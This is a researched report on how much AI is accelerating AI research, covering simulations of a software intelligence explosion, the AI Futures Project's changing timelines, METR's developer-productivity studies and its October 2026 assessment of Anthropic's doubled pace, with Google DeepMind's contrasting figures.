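| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | r | Days for the next doubling | Software progress compared with normal |
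|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 | 8 times |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 9 | 10.7 times |
| 28 | 8.7 | 0.82 | 11 | 8.2 times |
| 35 | 11.7 | 0.72 | 17 | 5.4 times |
| 46 | 22.3 | 0.57 | 58 | 1.6 times |

In this run, progress stops accelerating after less than five months, when r falls below 1, even though software has completed only 15 of the 88 possible doublings. The first year brings about 4.4 years of normal progress and the second only 1.4. Most of the gain comes from the initial jump in speed, because the later acceleration raises the pace by only a third.

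The result is very sensitive to the size of the initial speedup. With the other inputs unchanged, an initial speedup of 2 produces 1.1 years of normal progress in the first year, while a speedup of 32 produces 6.7. Halving the distance to the limit matters less, reducing the first year's progress from 4.4 years to a little over three.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. At least three years of normal progress, about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, took place within one year in 57% of runs and within four months in 41%. In 18% of runs, at least ten years of normal progress took place within one year.

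They conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as normal and could be more than 10 times as fast. For ten years of progress to happen in one, the limit would have to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, and r would have to stay favourable until software is close to that limit. They rule out progress 30 times as fast without a major paradigm change, because it would need about 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement.

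Accounting for the time needed to train new models hardly changes the results. As progress speeds up, developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. When Davidson and Houlden included this, the share of simulation runs with at least three years of progress in one year changed by about one percentage point. They also hold computing power constant, which makes the forecast too low if companies keep buying chips. Their assumption that nobody ever pauses to check the AI's work or make it safe makes the forecast too high.

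### How much the guesses matter

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that the formal model made weak evidence look stronger than it was. For example, Davidson and Houlden guess that better training material could improve learning 3-fold to 300-fold, but the critic saw no reason the figure could not be 3,000 or 3 million. Known physical limits barely constrain these guesses. The critic also noted that several estimates of the initial speedup depend on asking a handful of AI company employees.

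Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. He agreed that the distance to the limit is much more uncertain than the simulation's range suggests. For the most speculative guesses, he had asked people with relevant expertise and had others review the results. He thinks writing down the inputs still helps, because readers can replace them and see how the results change.

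One such test supports part of his defence. When Davidson raised the maximum gain beyond human learning from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>, the chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points. The weakest guesses therefore mainly affect the chances of the most extreme outcomes. The three-year forecast depends on the initial speedup, for which there is also little evidence, and on an assumption about computing power that stays the same in every random draw.

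### Why the acceleration might end much sooner

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software-driven acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold. They expect AI researchers to run short of computing power for experiments long before they run out of possible improvements, so the tenfold figure is not an estimate of software's limit.

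Davidson and Houlden's simulation avoids this problem by using a Cobb-Douglas function (ρ = 0), in which a 1% rise in labour always has the same percentage effect, however scarce compute becomes. Suppose instead that the effect shrinks as AI labour grows relative to compute, with everything else unchanged. If labour and compute count equally when AI takes over the research, and r is 1.2, a 1% rise in research labour initially raises total research input by 0.5%. Progress accelerates only while that figure stays above 0.5/r, or 0.42%.

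With the ρ of −0.43 that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, it falls below 0.42% after software has improved only 2.2-fold. At −0.2, the lowest value in the range that Davidson considers most likely, it does so after a 5.4-fold improvement. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion can therefore hold even if labour and compute are easier to substitute for each other than the manufacturing figure implies, but it requires a moderate r. If r starts at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, the acceleration lasts until software has improved about 70-fold, even with a ρ of −0.43.

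These calculations show when progress stops getting faster. Progress could still stay well above its old pace for some time afterwards, as it does in Davidson and Houlden's median run.

Epoch AI's earlier work suggested that an explosion driven by software alone was about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. Erdil and Barnett treat it as unlikely by default because research also needs experiments. Their disagreement with Davidson and Houlden is mostly about how well AI labour can replace experiments, so a better estimate of how far software is from its limit would do little to settle it.

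### The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies less on estimates of r than on estimates of how long people would need to build better AI. In 2025, the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own research. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without more training compute, then adjusts those times for the speedup from AI.

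The scenario's first milestone, in March 2027, is a "superhuman coder" that matches the best human programmers in AI research but works faster, and many copies of it can run at once. The next is a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters saw a 15% chance that this would take no further work. Otherwise, they thought people would need about four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. They assumed that the superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress five times as fast, cutting the four years to about ten months, or less if the speedup grew along the way.

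Davidson and Houlden calculate that the whole scenario would fit about ten years of normal progress into 13 months. In their simulation, the chance of an even faster explosion is roughly 20%.

The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

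The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed how they estimated the effective compute needed for that milestone (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had relied on time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, but nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. They added two other measures, the speedup AI gives programmers and AI companies' revenue. This moved their dates only slightly.

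The largest recent shift came three months later, in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone produced a pace multiplier of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

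They stress that speeding up progress 1.7-fold is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If labour and compute have equal weights, and efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, researchers would have to become about seven times as productive to speed up progress that much.

All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

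Lifland and colleagues used several methods and got dates more than a year apart. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the productivity gains that AI company staff report gives mid-2028, even though staff may overstate those gains.

Lifland and colleagues got their earliest median date, February 2027, by keeping only the runs of their older model that reach a multiplier of 1.7 by November 2026. This is a fragile basis for a forecast, because few runs meet that condition and the researchers could not determine why the model had been wrong. When they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, which fits a slower rise, the predicted dates moved later.

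In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should shift to earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario rather than a possibility. He also thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months before they did, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid progress inside their companies.

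The two largest changes in the group's forecasts came mainly from revising how much AI speeds up research before AI can do all of the research itself. The group moved its dates back by years in 2025 because it assumed a smaller speedup, and moved them forward in 2026 because METR's estimate was higher. Neither change depended on new evidence about how far software can improve. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, AI alone could have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 to 2.4.

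## Speedups measured among developers and inside AI companies

Forecasters have moved their predicted dates by years because of estimates of how much AI already speeds up research. Some of these estimates are of how much more productive AI makes individual researchers. Others are of how much it speeds up a whole company's progress, which is usually a much smaller effect.

### The trial METR could not repeat

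The best-controlled measurement of how AI affects developers' speed found a slowdown. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for. It reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers estimated that AI had sped them up by about 20%.

That result is now dated, because the developers used tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many had little practice with them. METR also ran an agent by itself on a small set of the same tasks. Its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Agents have improved a lot since then, but METR reported in March 2026 in its *Notes*, a page of short research updates, that maintainers would still reject about half of the test-passing code that recent agents wrote for a standard benchmark. The developers' misjudgement matters more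 today than the slowdown, because most later uplift figures are self-reported.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that this probably biased the measured speedup downwards, since the people who gain most from AI have the most reason to stay away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once. It judged the new data unreliable and began redesigning the experiment. The refusals suggest that developers value AI highly, but the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping them.

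Researchers can estimate speedups without a comparison group by using records of people's work with agents. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken a person without AI, then compared those estimates with the time the staff spent typing to the agent. METR treats the resulting time savings as an upper bound. It checked the language model's estimates against only 34 tasks with known times, and people often give agents tasks they would never have done by hand.

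### Self-reports, from 1.4-fold to 12-fold

A survey by METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work, because the two can differ. The median answer was 3-fold for speed and between 1.4-fold and 2-fold for value, depending on the wording. For example, an agent might take one hour to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher 20 hours by hand. That is a 20-fold speedup, but the researcher gains nothing if the dashboard is worth only an hour of ordinary work.

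METR asked people how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. METR intended two of its three value questions to be roughly equivalent, but people answered them differently, which suggests that they don't have a stable figure in mind.

Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The trial that found a slowdown was under way in March 2025. It studied a different group, so the survey answer could still be right, but METR saw other signs of exaggeration. Seven people gave answers of 10-fold or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff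 reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was also far from random.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gave a median self-reported productivity gain of 4x from an internal Slack poll of about 130 people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, saying he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the gain were real. He wanted to know what the poll had asked and how long people spent answering. He thought that if Anthropic didn't consider the survey meaningful, it should have said so or left it out.

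The same system card put AI's effect on the overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. A fourfold uplift is consistent with this. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights, that uplift doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but speeds up overall progress only about 1.4-fold. The poll's estimate could still be far too high, because the poll did not distinguish the speed of work from its value.

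Anthropic had relied on even smaller surveys before, with fewer than 20 people each. In its February risk report, the company used one of them to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

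By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting an average uplift of about 12-fold from the company's most capable internal model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Comparing it with the median of 4-fold in March also exaggerates the growth, because a few enthusiasts can raise an average much more than a median.

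### What eight times as much code implies

The amount of code developers produce is easier to measure than its value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. The figure had been 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

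In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to work out what researcher uplift this implied. He assumed that researchers had spent about half their time coding before AI and that AI did not help with anything else. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift is then:

U = M<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that used to go into coding.

This result hardly changes whether code and other work are poor substitutes for each other or very good ones. If they are poor substitutes, extra code is soon of little use, and researchers move their time elsewhere. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain in coding speed is enough to explain the same output.

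| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa based on asking people what they found reasonable. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9-fold if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and 4.3-fold if they used to spend 70%.

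The main problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa used a middle value of 1.83 to reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, which lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they would not have bothered with before, and some may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a whole project's statistics for a single sanity check.

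The estimate could also be too low, because AI now helps with more than code. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8-fold to 3.2-fold. Kwa settled on about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree. His estimate is lower than what Anthropic's staff reported in March and higher than most answers in METR's survey, which is plausible for a company that uses AI more heavily than almost any other.

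Counting discoveries avoids relying on self-reports or lines of code. In an August 2026 study for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration due to language models. Such records measure output directly, but discoveries can also increase because more people are searching or more money is being spent. The records also cover fields where success is easy to recognise, which are the ones where AI does best.

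### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Measuring the pace of a whole company's progress requires seeing its unreleased models. METR came closest to doing this between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

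METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction affected its findings, so they know which conclusions they have to take on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

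Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified, easily graded tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's evidence doesn't show that AI has improved twice as fast at open-ended work, where agents have done much worse in tests.

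The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the year to October 2026 brought almost as much progress as two years at the earlier pace.

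The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how far apart easy and hard tasks lie on its scale. If the hardest tasks are further apart than assumed, recent models have improved by more than the index shows. Other assumptions gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR didn't rely on the index alone, but readers can't weigh the other evidence because Anthropic redacted so much of it.

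When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index might have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's trend could be the better guide to real progress.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. It called this judgement very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

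Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

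The difference matters because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to a doubling. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In November, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

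The size of the speedup surprised many people who follow the subject. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in a system card six weeks earlier.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

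METR had access to Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check the figures, but METR was more certain of this than of any of its conclusions about AI's share.

A single large jump could also look like a faster trend. Mythos Preview was the first model in a new family above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. In the spring, Anthropic's analysis placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier AECI trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above that trend. Judging by public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off gain and that the pace had not changed.

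The unreleased models make it less likely that a one-off jump explains the whole rise, because their scores kept rising faster than the old trend after the jump. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A jump might still explain part of the rise. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope, which also fitted the data well. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after staff got access to Mythos. By this reading, the index has risen about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast since Mythos, and the rest of the apparent acceleration was a one-off gain.

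A third possibility is that Anthropic was late to a speedup that had nothing to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's running thread begun in 2024, points out that progress at the frontier of the ordinary ECI also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models drove that acceleration, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up about twofold once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024.

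Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on conditions like these.

Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to coding agents, because agents were not good enough at the time. That acceleration could also explain why the ratio is lower with all developers included, since OpenAI's faster progress would already be part of the earlier trend. It also shows that a doubled pace can last for a year or more without much help from AI, which fits METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. METR nonetheless thinks that AI had become the main cause by October 2026,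 but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. One Anthropic researcher preferred an explanation that the published assessment describes only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

Industry-wide comparisons can mislead in a similar way, because a total can accelerate even when no single company does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives revenue as an example. Frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

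Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for them, since otherwise their new ideas would wait in a queue. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which algorithmic progress is proportional to:

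(research labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If Anthropic raised research compute by the same factor as AI raised labour, compute would account for 45% of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, so AI's direct help would account for 55% of that, or 44% of the total acceleration. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share falls below half.

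The extra compute doesn't count toward self-sustaining acceleration, which this report defines to exclude growth in computing power. A company that can keep the faster pace only by buying more chips will slow down when it can't get them. In another sense, AI may have caused the whole speedup, because Anthropic might not have bought the compute if AI had not made its researchers so productive.

### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

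Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

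Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, sounded less sceptical in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

The October report and Kavukcuoglu's remark could both be accurate, because a pace multiplier can compare current progress either with progress before AI helped or with what progress would be now without that help. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need increasing help from AI just to keep its old pace. Its multiplier would then be 1 by the first comparison and well above 1 by the second. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses the first comparison, so it could understate AI's contribution.

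The two companies may also differ in how much their researchers use AI or in how good their internal models are. DeepMind's figures come from the company itself, while METR is independent but published only part of its evidence. Both rely mainly on an internal index that outsiders cannot reproduce. The evidence for a doubled pace currently comes from one company.

### From a doubled pace back to researcher uplift

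If AI did double the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have raised researchers' productivity far more than twofold. Cotra estimates the gain by working backwards through the bottlenecks between researchers' productivity and overall progress. Training compute contributes to progress but has not grown faster, so algorithmic progress must have run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to make up the difference. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, researchers' productivity must have risen by the square of that factor, or 4-fold to 9-fold.

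The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and experiment compute grows no faster than before.

| Pace multiplier due to AI | Uplift needed if efficiency normally triples yearly | If efficiency normally grows 10-fold yearly | If efficiency triples yearly and labour has a one-third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| 1.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 19 |
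| 2 | 11 | 7.0 | 38 |

The top row shows the uplift needed if METR's ratio for all developers is right and AI caused all of the acceleration. With equal weights, the required uplift is about 3 to 4, close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. The bottom right figure of 38 is hard to believe, since it is three times what staff claimed even in an informal poll. If labour has only a one-third weight, as some spending data suggest, either the speedup due to AI was much smaller than twofold or extra experiment compute produced part of it.

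Cotra's own estimate for late 2026 is about a 10-fold uplift, higher than her starting range. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human staff and compute grow at about their old rates, which used to be enough to keep the old pace. So the uplift from AI has to keep rising to sustain a faster pace.

Suppose, for example, that efficiency, staff and experiment compute all normally triple each year, that labour and compute have equal weights, and that each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard. If AI then raised researchers' productivity fourfold overnight, the pace of algorithmic progress would double.

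| Months later | Pace of algorithmic progress if uplift stays at 4 (normal = 1) | Uplift needed to keep the pace at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 36 |

If the uplift stays at 4, the pace doubles at first but falls most of the way back to normal within a year. Efficiency ends up at twice the level it would otherwise have reached, a one-off gain that puts the company seven or eight months ahead permanently. To keep the pace doubled, the uplift has to reach 10 after about five months and 36 after a year.

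These figures fit Cotra's estimate if AI has been the main cause of the acceleration for only a few months. They don't fit the idea that AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace since October 2025, because even the staff's figure of 12-fold is far below 36-fold. So either other factors caused much of the early acceleration, as METR thinks, or the difficulty of finding new ideas at Anthropic is rising more slowly than the example assumes.

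Cotra compares a 10-fold uplift to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which she stresses is different from having ten times as many researchers. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people. She finds it encouraging that her estimate agrees with the staff polls, but this is weak evidence because her calculation can give almost any answer from 3 to 38 with defensible inputs, and METR's own trial showed how badly people can misjudge their productivity.

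The doubling counts against the view that AI has brought only a few small one-off gains, if METR is right about its cause. No single fixed improvement would have kept progress well above its old pace for months if ideas were getting harder to find at anything like the rate in the example, so AI must have kept becoming more useful to researchers. But Anthropic was also hiring and adding compute during that time, and part of each new model's usefulness came from those inputs. The doubling therefore can't show whether AI's own contribution would be enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that sustained acceleration would take about 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

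METR's main fit also has only two slopes. This pattern would appear if the pace jumped to a new level in October 2025 and stayed there, but it might also appear if the pace has been rising ever since. dprkay suspects the pace has kept rising, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and about twice as fast only recently. The error bars are too wide to tell, and dprkay admits that the data might even fit a single straight line. Data from more models would help, but many of those models will be internal ones whose scores only Anthropic can release. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion too.
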